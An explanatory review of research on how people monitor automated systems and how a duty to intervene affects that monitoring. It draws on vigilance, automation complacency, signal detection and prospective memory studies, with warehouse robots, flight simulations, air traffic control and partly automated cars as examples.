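# How the duty to intervene affects people who monitor automated systems

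## What does a supervisor of an automated system do, and what does an intervention duty add?

In supervisory control, a person plans a task, instructs an automated system to do it, watches the system and steps in when necessary. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, operators supervise power stations and chemical plants, and programmers now supervise AI agents that write and run code on their own. The idea came from space flight. Radio signals take so long to reach a distant vehicle that people on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment, so the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed that the vehicle's computers handle the fine control while people set the goals.

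Most people who supervise automated systems have two duties at once. Routine monitoring means watching the system in normal running for signs that something is wrong. An intervention duty adds the responsibility to pause, stop, override or take over from the system when conditions call for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes both duties in its definition of human oversight. The paper is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Both duties draw on the same person's attention, and it is not clear how having a duty to intervene affects how well that person monitors.

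### Sheridan's five roles

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of five roles. Suppose an operator at a desk in a warehouse supervises six robots that carry pallets.

- **Plan.** The operator decides which orders go out first and when each robot will charge.
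- **Instruct.** The operator enters routes and speed limits into the computer that runs the robots.
- **Monitor.** The operator watches the robots, which usually behave normally, and makes small adjustments, such as a lower speed limit in a wet aisle.
- **Intervene.** The operator breaks into the automatic control, to end one task and start another or to deal with an emergency by hand.
- **Learn.** The operator works out from the day's events how to plan better.

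The roles feed back into one another at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring. Intervening usually leads back to instructing after a longer delay, and learning changes the plans even more slowly. Monitoring and intervening are easy to confuse because both can involve touching the controls. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish them by whether the automatic control loop keeps running. Lowering a robot's speed limit, for example, counts as monitoring because the robot continues to drive itself.

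They also stress that one supervisor may serve many automated units, and that nobody can be aware of every event in such a system at once. The warehouse operator therefore checks only some of the robots at a time. Even on a quiet day, she can't watch the other five while she is looking at Robot 3.

Two recent papers apply the scheme to AI agents. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own tasks and had them diagram how they supervised. The result has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. "Intervene" is no longer a single stage, and waiting is now a separate one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) keep Sheridan's five functions and judge monitoring the hardest to keep doing well, because attention drifts and unusual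 events start to look familiar. They propose that supervisors put much of their effort into setting rules before the agent starts, including the conditions under which a person must step in. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and someone would still have a duty to intervene under their proposal.

### Four ways to intervene

Although intervening is one of the five roles, a duty to intervene can still add something to a monitoring job, because many people watch automation without any power over it. The warehouse operator, for example, could be responsible only for reporting a swaying load to a technician on the floor, who would decide what to do. Giving the operator a stop button would change the job even if nobody ever pressed it, because the operator would have to keep in mind when to use it, decide on the spot, and answer for the result. A clean test of the duty would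 compare these two jobs with everything else held equal.

In the simplest intervention that Sheridan and Hennessy mention, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, but other interventions demand far more.

| Duty | Example | Time it takes | Skill it takes | Cost of a mistaken use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Robot 3 waits while a visitor crosses the aisle | A moment to press, then a wait until the aisle is clear | Little beyond spotting the hazard | A short delay, provided the operator restarts the robot |
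| Stopping for good | Robot 3 shuts down with its pallet half-way | A moment to press, then a long clean-up, perhaps by others | Little to press, more to judge when | Lost work, a blocked aisle and a restart |
| Correcting a single action | The operator sends Robot 3 left at one junction instead of right | Usually under a minute | Knowledge of what the robot was about to do and why another choice is better | One bad decision in place of a good one |
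| Taking over manually | The operator drives Robot 3 with a joystick | As long as the trouble lasts | Practised manual control | The operator's own driving errors, with five robots unwatched meanwhile |

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by mental effort, using the example of a car that parks itself. The least demanding is to halt the car while small children walk past, then let it continue. Taking the wheel for a while to keep the car off the soil around a tree requires more effort. Higher still is changing one threshold for this occasion, so that the car turns back at a greater distance from the tree. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change after which the automation resumes. This excludes an emergency stop, which ends the process, though in practice supervisors may be able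 to intervene in Herrmann's sense, make an emergency stop, or do both.

An intervention that takes little effort can still do great harm. A permanent stop takes one press but can be among the most harmful things a supervisor does. Manual takeover demands effort throughout. According to Herrmann, a driver who parks by hand assesses and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds, which leaves little attention for anything else. *Embodied Supervision* (2024), a study of supervisors who feel the automation's commands through a moving control, treats taking over control as suspending the supervisory role. Manual skill also fades in people who only watch, as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out, so a formerly expert operator may take over with a beginner's skill.

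A supervisor who has a button may still be unable to use it well. According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on understanding when action is necessary and having the control to carry it out. Whether an intervention is feasible depends on factors such as how often it is needed, how much effort it takes, and what harm a wrong or missing intervention would do. The four duties differ so much in these ways that a finding about people with a pause button may apply poorly to people who must take the joystick.

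### Waiting, acting and returning

An intervention duty can affect monitoring while the supervisor waits, acts, and returns to watching. These periods differ greatly in length. If the warehouse operator takes over a robot twice in an eight-hour shift, for three minutes each time, acting takes up six of the 480 minutes. Even a small loss of monitoring while waiting would therefore affect nearly the whole shift. A total loss while acting would affect only about one per cent of it, although a second robot could fail during that time.

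A duty to intervene may make a supervisor worse at monitoring even when no intervention is under way. Any such loss is a readiness cost. One reason to expect it is the dual-task cost, which *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes as slower responses, more errors or both when people do two tasks together instead of one alone. But waiting to press a button may not be a second task in this sense. It may be closer to prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intended action later while busy with something else.

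Supervisors waiting for a problem can miss it, whether or not they have a button to press. People detect less the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study to N. H. Mackworth, who in 1948 found a robust decline after the first half hour. Urging people to pay attention did not prevent the decline, but a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it. An interruption is therefore not necessarily bad for the watcher. People may also develop automation complacency, checking a system less often than its reliability warrants.

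When the operator intervenes on one of the six robots, this interrupts their monitoring of the other five, which keep running. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* distinguishes interruptions from distractions. Someone distracted by a loud conversation only has to ignore it, but someone interrupted by a new task must suspend the old one, remember where they left off, intend to come back to it, and do the new task as well. The paper lists the usual effects of interruption. People sometimes forget to resume the old task, and when they do resume it, they tend to be slower and make more errors.

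**Returning.** After putting down the joystick, the operator still needs time to resume monitoring. Researchers measure part of that time as the resumption lag, the interval before the first action on the resumed task. The operator has to rebuild situation awareness, which is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. The most common definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies it to people who supervise self-driving vehicles from a distance. In the warehouse, the operator perceives that Robot 5 is standing still, comprehends that it is waiting for Robot 2 to move, and projects that the aisle will jam within a minute. An operator who has just spent three minutes on Robot 3 might regain perception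 at a glance but still lack comprehension and projection.

### Measuring how well someone watches

Judging how well someone monitors a system requires both the hit rate, which is the share of real faults they report, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal states they wrongly report as faults. The hit rate is a poor measure on its own because a watcher who reported a fault at every glance would score 100 per cent.

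Signal detection theory combines the two. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI systems in its terms: overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify intervening. In the warehouse the evidence might be how much a load appears to sway. Safe loads sway a little and unsafe ones sway more, but the two overlap, so the operator needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports any load that seems to sway more than that. How far apart safe and unsafe loads lie, for this operator, is the operator's sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

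d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the watcher cannot tell faults from normal states. A c of zero means the watcher favours neither answer, a positive c means the watcher wants more evidence before reporting a fault, and a negative c means the watcher reports faults readily.

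In an invented case, a warehouse operator at first only reports unsafe loads to a technician, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The warehouse then gives the operator a stop button, and the hit rate falls to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 4%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| With a stop button | 80% | 4% | 0.84 + 1.75 = 2.59 | about 0.45 |

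The button has hardly changed the operator's sensitivity, although the hit rate has fallen. The operator can still tell safe loads from unsafe ones as well as before, but now wants more evidence before calling a load unsafe. That makes sense if a false alarm used to send the technician on a short walk and now halts a robot. If the hit rate had instead fallen to 80% and the false alarm rate had risen to 20%, d′ would have dropped to about 1.68 with c still at zero, which would have been a real loss of discrimination.

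The change can still cause harm. Out of 1,000 loads, of which 20 are unsafe, the operator used to catch 18 and raise 98 false alarms, and now catches 16 and raises about 39. Whether some 59 fewer false alarms justify two more missed loads depends on how badly a falling load would injure anyone underneath. More rest or a better screen might restore lost sensitivity, but a raised criterion calls for new instructions or a less disruptive kind of intervention. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a parallel in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed rather than their eyesight.

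The measures have limits that matter for reading any study of supervisors. The formula for d′ separates sensitivity cleanly from criterion only if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for faults and for normal states, and simple yes-or-no reports cannot show whether it does. The measures also require someone to know afterwards which states were faults, which is easier with pallets than with AI agents. Baum and colleagues note that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth.

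Lapses complicate this further because a person who looks away reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. Suppose the operator in the first row of the table stops looking for one-ninth of the time but keeps the same sensitivity and criterion the rest of the time. The hit rate falls to 80% and the false-alarm rate to about 8.9%, which changes d′ to about 2.19 and c to about 0.25. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a more cautious criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

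A loss of sensitivity normally increases false alarms and a stricter criterion reduces them, so the direction of change shows which has occurred. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that this test fails if false alarms start near zero, because they cannot fall much further. It is common for watchers to almost never raise a false alarm when faults are rare and easy to recognise.

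Because of this problem, researchers have disputed the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one pair attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to lower sensitivity. A later meta-analysis of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate review, found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues replied that many such losses could result from the missing false alarms. They asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, to provoke more mistakes. Across all the words, sensitivity seemed to decline over time. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the decline disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Critics object that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the earlier literature. More recently, when researchers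 reanalysed a large data set with a method that counts lapses separately, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, and they found evidence that people had at times stopped responding altogether.

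## Do other duties make supervisors miss failures, or keep them alert?

Most supervisors have other work while they watch. Pilots manage fuel and talk to air traffic controllers, and the warehouse operator plans routes and answers the radio. This work could distract them from the automation, so that they miss failures. It could also keep them awake and in practice during the long periods when nothing goes wrong. Researchers have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend on whether the extra work involves the system they are watching, and on how often there is something to do. A duty to intervene is hard to classify because it involves that system but may give the supervisor nothing to do for months.

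### Watching gauges while flying

The best-known evidence that other work harms monitoring comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

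Each participant had three tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they kept two tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and pumps occasionally failed. The third task was to look after four temperature and pressure gauges. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, and a fault pushed one off centre.

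People did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. When the computer detected a fault, it lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to spot the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. Uncaught faults disappeared after ten seconds. There were 16 faults every ten minutes, and the researchers varied how many the computer missed.

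| Reliability of the automation | Faults the computer corrected in ten minutes | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and high | 14 | 2 |
| Constant and low | 9 | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate ten-minute blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The researchers told participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

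People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but a large gap opened within about 20 minutes. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who checked the gauges at regular intervals and recognised any fault in view would catch 82% of faults by checking about every 12 seconds, and 33% by checking every 30 seconds.

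Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations. Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, and they responded equally fast to the failures they caught. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors were not neglecting their other work. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting faults altogether. People used to constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people used to variable automation.

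More practice at intervening did not seem to help either. Among people with constant automation, those who had seven failures to catch every ten minutes did no better than those who had two. This comparison involved only about a dozen people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In the second experiment, people only had to look after the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure, whether the automation was constant or variable. They also had a simple duty to intervene, which they used often: they pressed a key to correct each fault that the computer missed. A duty to respond therefore does not ruin monitoring by itself. It might still have slightly hurt or helped their monitoring, but the experiment could not detect this because everyone had a key to press.

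Failures are much rarer in most real systems. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman used a similar simulation in which the automation failed only once. Fewer people noticed the failure when they also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel than when they only monitored the gauges. People with all three tasks were also less likely to notice it near the end of the half-hour session than near the start, which is consistent with the vigilance decrement.

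Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested whether monitoring was poor because the gauges sat at the edge of the display while the manual tasks sat in the middle. They moved the gauges to the centre and tested 12 people. Monitoring was still poor when reliability was constant and still good when it varied. Placing the gauges directly over the tracking display in another version of the simulation did not solve the problem either, so people can apparently fail to check a display that is right in front of them.

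### A computer aid that did little harm

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for the same kind of complacency a few years earlier in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and found very little. Forty students spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen that showed 16 aircraft, labelled with their altitudes, on two flight paths. They had to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, judge whether the two were in conflict, and if so give one a new altitude. A computer pointed out these pairs for half of the students, but it missed two conflicts, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

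The computer aid missed two conflicts for each of the 20 students who used it. Those students caught 35 of the 40 missed conflicts, and the students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. The aid made students slower at first. They took an average of 28 seconds to find the first missed conflict, compared with 14 seconds for students without it. For the second missed conflict, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, which is not a reliable difference.

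The result probably differed partly because these students had no separate tracking or fuel task. All their work was on the radar screen, so a student busy with one aircraft was still looking at the others' labels. The instructions may also have mattered. Thackray and Touchstone told students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their job, and they suspect that this kept the students motivated. Participants in the gauge experiment were told to concentrate on something else. The radar experiment also had only two failures per student, so a modest increase in misses could have gone undetected.

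The radar students had to respond to something every 200 seconds on average, but they still became bored and tired. Their average boredom rating rose from 3.1 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale. Students without the aid took about 20 seconds to find a pair at the same altitude during the first hour and 30 seconds during the second. Among the 40 conflicts used in the comparison, every miss by either group came in the last half hour. So an event every few minutes was not enough to keep the students alert for two hours, even though each one required some thought and a decision.

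### Where attention goes

The two main explanations of why the manual tasks hurt monitoring have different implications for someone who only has to be ready to press a button.

One explanation concerns how people divide their attention among several displays. The tracking circle always needs another correction, so the operator always has a reason to look at it. The operator has a reason to look at the gauges only if the computer might have missed something, and people look less after a while with automation that behaves the same way every time. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who first meet a device in routine conditions form a fixed view of it, which they then stop questioning. It is harder to form a fixed view of automation that keeps changing.

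When failures are rare and other work is urgent, it can be sensible for a supervisor to check the automation less often, even though this means sometimes missing a failure. The researchers measured key presses rather than eye movements, so they could not directly observe how often people checked. But people who faced seven failures every ten minutes had good reason to check often, and they still missed most of the failures. That looks more like complacency than a sensible use of time, although the instruction to concentrate on flying must have encouraged it.

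The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed the other explanation, multiple-resource theory, around 1980. He proposed that people have several limited supplies of mental capacity instead of one. Seeing and hearing draw on different supplies, as do spatial and verbal work. Responding draws on a different supply from perceiving and thinking. Two tasks interfere more when they are difficult and when they draw on the same supplies. Driving a robot by joystick interferes badly with watching five others on camera because both need the eyes and spatial judgement. Listening to a radio message should interfere less.

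Multiple-resource theory and the attention-allocation account both imply that continuous manual work will harm monitoring and that an unused override will do little harm. In multiple-resource theory, a supervisor who isn't pressing the override button makes no response and has no extra display to read, so interference should begin when they start to intervene and end when they finish. Remembering when to press the button may take some capacity, but that is a separate question about remembered intentions. On the attention-allocation account, an override is harmless because it gives the supervisor nowhere else to look. Monitoring suffers when other work, such as email, draws the supervisor's gaze away, and having an override won't necessarily bring it back.

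In the gauge experiment, people with constant and variable automation had the same tracking and fuel tasks, and the computer left both groups the same number of faults on average. Overlapping demands therefore cannot explain why one group caught 82% of failures and the other 33%. Something about the automation's behaviour changed how people used the capacity they had.

The demands of the other tasks still matter, however. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 24 people did the same three tasks by hand, and the researchers then automated one task at a time for ten minutes. When the computer took over the tracking or the fuel task, people responded faster to the gauges and were probably more accurate. The benefit shrank as they repeated the exercise. Multiple-resource theory easily explains the decline, since a practised task takes less capacity and leaves more for the gauges. The manual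 part of a job may therefore interfere more with monitoring when a supervisor is new to it.

### Taking the task back for a while

There is also a good argument for giving supervisors more to do. A person who only watches may become bored, lose track of the system and lose the skill to run it, as Bainbridge warned. Psychologists often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, because people do badly when they have far too little to do as well as when they have far too much. The people in the gauge experiment were busy with other tasks, and work on the gauges themselves might have helped them.

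*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested the effect of briefly returning an automated task to people. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for three half-hour sessions while a computer managed an engine display. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the computer. In another group, only people who had monitored badly up to then took it over. The control groups left the engine task to the computer throughout.

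For the first 40 minutes of the 90-minute experiment, all the groups were poor at detecting automation failures. Two groups then took the task back and did it manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures for the rest of the experiment.

It isn't clear why the manual spell worked. Doing the task by hand may have reminded people what a fault looked like, and the switch itself may also have broken the routine, much as a change in reliability did in the 1993 experiment. A manual spell would do both, but the reason it works matters for an intervention duty. The supervisor needs real work if the benefit comes from handling the task, whereas a change of display or a short break might do as well if it comes from breaking the routine.

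In the 1992 experiment, people were no worse at a task after a computer had done it for ten minutes. That is reassuring about brief automation, but ten minutes is far too short to test whether operators lose skill when they go for months without touching the controls.

### How much to leave to the supervisor

Designers can leave part of a task with the supervisor permanently, instead of handing the whole task back from time to time. Hancock tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator (*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, 2013). The pilots steered, watched a set of gauges and lights, and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found each target, chose a weapon and fired it. In the other, the computer found the target and chose the weapon, but the pilot checked its choice and gave the command to fire.

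The pilots responded to faults on the gauges and lights in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept the final command, and in 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. They missed almost no faults in either condition, so the benefit of keeping the command was responding about half a second faster. The extra work also made their steering less accurate.

Even this half-second may have another cause. When the computer did the firing, Hancock asked the pilots to count the targets it destroyed correctly, which could have slowed them down. Giving the final command was also regular work, since a target appeared about once a minute. It resembles a supervisor's job of approving every action more than one of waiting for an emergency.

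Many other experiments have compared automation that does more of a job with automation that does less. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of each step, or takes on later steps in the sequence from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A meta-analysis of 18 such experiments found that as the degree of automation rose, people and automation together did better in normal operation, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

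| What the experiments measured | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

A correlation of 1 would mean performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 would mean it got worse with every step. The correlation for performance after a breakdown came from nine of the 18 experiments, and their results were not all consistent.

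Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. One possible reason for the drop in performance is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, so a supervisor who chooses the actions may keep a better picture of the system in mind.

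The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt, more broadly, that experimental data can be used to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can foresee from simple ones. If they are right, the lumberjack effect may be a poor guide to how people perform in a power station, even if it describes laboratory tasks fairly well.

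*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with many more people than most earlier studies. In the experiment, 204 students did a simulated air traffic control job for 90 minutes. For half of them, the computer highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass each other safely. The student had to decide which pairs were in conflict and separate them. For the other half, the computer separated the conflicting aircraft itself. Both kinds of automation missed six of the 30 conflicts.

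So a student with the highlighting had 30 conflicts to resolve, or one every three minutes. A student with the more automated system had only the six that the system missed, or one every 15 minutes. All the students also had to accept aircraft into their airspace and hand them on to the next controller, so even those with few conflicts had other work to do.

Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, but they did not resolve reliably fewer of them. Making regular decisions therefore seems to have made people faster, but not more likely to catch a failure. The students who made those decisions also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely, perhaps because the computer had highlighted some of those pairs.

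Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students to rate their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's workload rating rose one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. When fatigue rose one point, the odds fell by a factor of 1.40. Workload made no difference in an earlier experiment by the same group, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, giving supervisors more decisions to make will help only while they have capacity to spare.

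### Bored drivers or overloaded ones?

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. A busier drive should help these drivers notice hazards if they miss them because they are bored, but make things worse if they miss them because they are overloaded.

One experiment tested this with 60 licensed drivers, mostly around 20 years old, in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. Other cars were waiting at junctions along the road. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out slightly into the lane, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. A waiting car appeared every four seconds for some drivers and every two seconds for others.

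Drivers on the busier road detected a smaller share of the dangerous cars. They also reported feeling less engaged at the end than at the start, while drivers on the quieter road reported no reliable change. In both groups, detection fell after the first ten minutes. Over the drive, drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones (lower sensitivity) and less willing to report a car as dangerous (a stricter criterion). They rated the task as high in mental demand and effort. These results fit overload better than boredom as an explanation for the missed cars.

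The result is only weak evidence against giving supervisors useful work. Drivers on the busier road had more to inspect but no more control over the car. Each waiting car was in view for only about a third of a second, so the task was more visually demanding than ordinary driving. The experiment also had no group that drove manually, so it can't show whether steering keeps people alert. But it does show that a simple button press every minute or so will not prevent the vigilance decrement, because detection still fell on the busier road, where there were 16 dangerous cars every ten minutes.

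Studies on real roads have not settled whether drivers of partly automated cars have too much to do or too little. Researchers often measure workload by asking drivers to press a switch whenever they feel a brief vibration. But people respond slowly both when they are overloaded and when they are drowsy, as Biondi (2024) points out in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*. Biondi's team found slow responses in partly automated cars and took them as a sign of low workload, while other teams have taken them as a sign of high workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier findings on workload as mixed. Slow responses are therefore poor evidence of either high or low workload unless the researchers also measured something else, such as brain activity or how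 sleepy the drivers felt.

### Why an unused override may not help

The activities that helped all made people keep examining the system and making decisions about it, even when nothing had gone wrong. The participants who took back the engine task had to look after the engines for ten minutes, regardless of how the engines were running. Hancock's pilots checked every target before firing, and the students with highlighted aircraft judged every pair.

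With an override, by contrast, the warehouse operator has to notice that Robot 3 is in trouble before she has a reason to press the stop button. If she has stopped checking the robots, having the button won't prompt her to start again. This may be why people were no better at watching the gauges with seven failures every ten minutes than with two. They pressed a key only for failures they had already caught, and got no signal about the ones they had missed.

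The amount of activity also matters. Ten minutes of manual control in 90 is about 11% of the time, while the warehouse operator's two short takeovers take up only about 1% of a shift. These experiments did not test so small an amount, and most emergency stops would involve much less activity. The operator could instead drive a robot by hand for ten minutes in every shift or choose some of its routes herself. She would have less attention for the other robots while doing this, and someone would have to decide when it was safe, which depends partly on staffing.

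An override might still help by making people feel responsible. Thackray and Touchstone thought the students in their study stayed attentive partly because they saw themselves as the computer's backup. But the students also had regular work on the same screen, so their attentiveness may have had little to do with that role.

Drivers are a harder test because they are both responsible for intervening and able to do so. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The car drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour while the driver supervised. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer.

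Victor and colleagues told some drivers about the automation's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. The drivers could override the automation throughout the drive, but had never needed to until then.

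## Does being ready to intervene cost anything when nothing happens?

Laboratory studies suggest that being ready to intervene can impair a person's other work even when nothing happens. People who have to remember to do something unusual later tend to do their current task a little worse, at least when the intention is fresh and the task is demanding. This effect is much less certain for a supervisor who last pressed her stop button months ago. No published experiment seems to compare people who can override a system with people who can only watch it, so the evidence has to come from tasks that share some features of that situation.

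### A button to remember

Being ready to use an override resembles a prospective-memory task because the person has to do something unusual at the right moment while busy with routine work. While checking six robots, the warehouse operator has to remember to press the stop button if a load sways badly.

People have two ways of remembering to do something later. They can keep the intention in mind and look out for the right moment, which takes effort. Or they can stop thinking about it and rely on something around them to bring it back, as a postbox reminds someone to post a letter. *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) draws on a theory in which people move between the two. A reminder in their surroundings can start them looking out deliberately, and leaving those surroundings can make them stop. Only deliberate looking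 out should produce a readiness cost.

Staying ready to override may take little deliberate effort, because the trigger is usually a fault, which the supervisor is already looking for. *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty on capacity* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that an intention interferes more when its trigger is something people would not otherwise need to examine. An operator who already watches the robots' loads should therefore need little extra effort to be ready to stop any robot whose load sways too far. Being ready to stop Robot 3 if a contractor walks past without a helmet should take more effort, because she also has to look at people's heads.

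An emergency duty differs from laboratory tasks most in how long it lasts. In a typical experiment, people remember an instruction for a minute or two and then carry it out. The longest delay in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues was 117 seconds. An emergency duty may stand for months, and even 20 eight-hour shifts last almost 5,000 times as long as that delay. The duty is also less specific. Experimental instructions specify exactly what to look for and which key to press, whereas a supervisor told to "stop it if something goes wrong" must judge what counts as wrong.

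Nobody can keep up a deliberate lookout for that long, so being ready to intervene may interfere less with other work as time passes. Wilson and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which this interference shrank as the delay grew, apparently because people looked out less. But in Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, people also forgot the special action more often as the delay rose from 37 to 117 seconds, although an earlier air traffic study found no such increase between one minute and five. A supervisor who has regained her full attention for monitoring may therefore no longer be ready to intervene.

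### One aircraft with a special instruction

Wilson and colleagues gave 78 students a simulated air traffic control job and analysed the results of 70. The students pressed one key to accept aircraft into their sector and another to hand them on to the next. They also had to spot pairs of aircraft that were going to pass too close together and change the altitude of one aircraft in each pair. Each student did 32 five-minute trials, each with three of these conflicts.

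During each trial, a message appeared beside one aircraft, telling the student to hand it off with an arrow key instead of the usual key. The aircraft became ready for handoff 37, 77 or 117 seconds later. Until then, the student had to remember the instruction while managing the rest of the traffic. A student who forgot would press the usual key out of habit.

| | Nothing to remember | Instruction to remember |
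|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 88% | 82% |
| Average time to hand off a routine aircraft | 3,044 ms | 3,106 ms |
| Average time to accept an aircraft | 2,818 ms | 2,864 ms |

Routine handoffs took 62 milliseconds longer while students had the instruction to remember, a statistically reliable difference (p = .012). This delay hardly matters in practice, because even if it affected all 13 routine handoffs in a typical five-minute trial, it would add up to less than a second. The difference for acceptances was not statistically reliable.

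The loss in conflict detection is more worrying, but the two percentages only describe the data. The 82% includes every conflict that overlapped with the period of remembering, however briefly. For the statistical test, Wilson and colleagues calculated what share of each conflict's development fell within that period. The greater the share, the less likely students were to detect the conflict (χ²(1) = 51.78, p < .001). Their estimate implies that the odds of detecting a conflict that developed entirely within the period were about 0.39 times the odds for one that did not overlap with it. That would lower detection from 88% to roughly 74%.

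Students may have been slower to hand off routine aircraft because they checked whether each one was the one the instruction was about. Detecting conflicts was unrelated to the instruction, but it was the hardest part of the job, so it was the most likely to suffer if anything else took up their attention. In a questionnaire afterwards, 70% of the students said they had rehearsed the instruction while they waited.

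The experiment can't show that remembering caused the whole loss. Every trial included a special instruction, so the experiment compared different periods of the same trials. The period of remembering always fell in the middle, when the traffic may have been different. Conflicts that fitted entirely inside that period also had to develop in less than two minutes, which left less time to spot them. In half the trials, the students had to leave their sector for 27 seconds during that period to manage another one, and the analysis of conflict detection did not account for this. Separate trials with no special instruction would have avoided all these problems.

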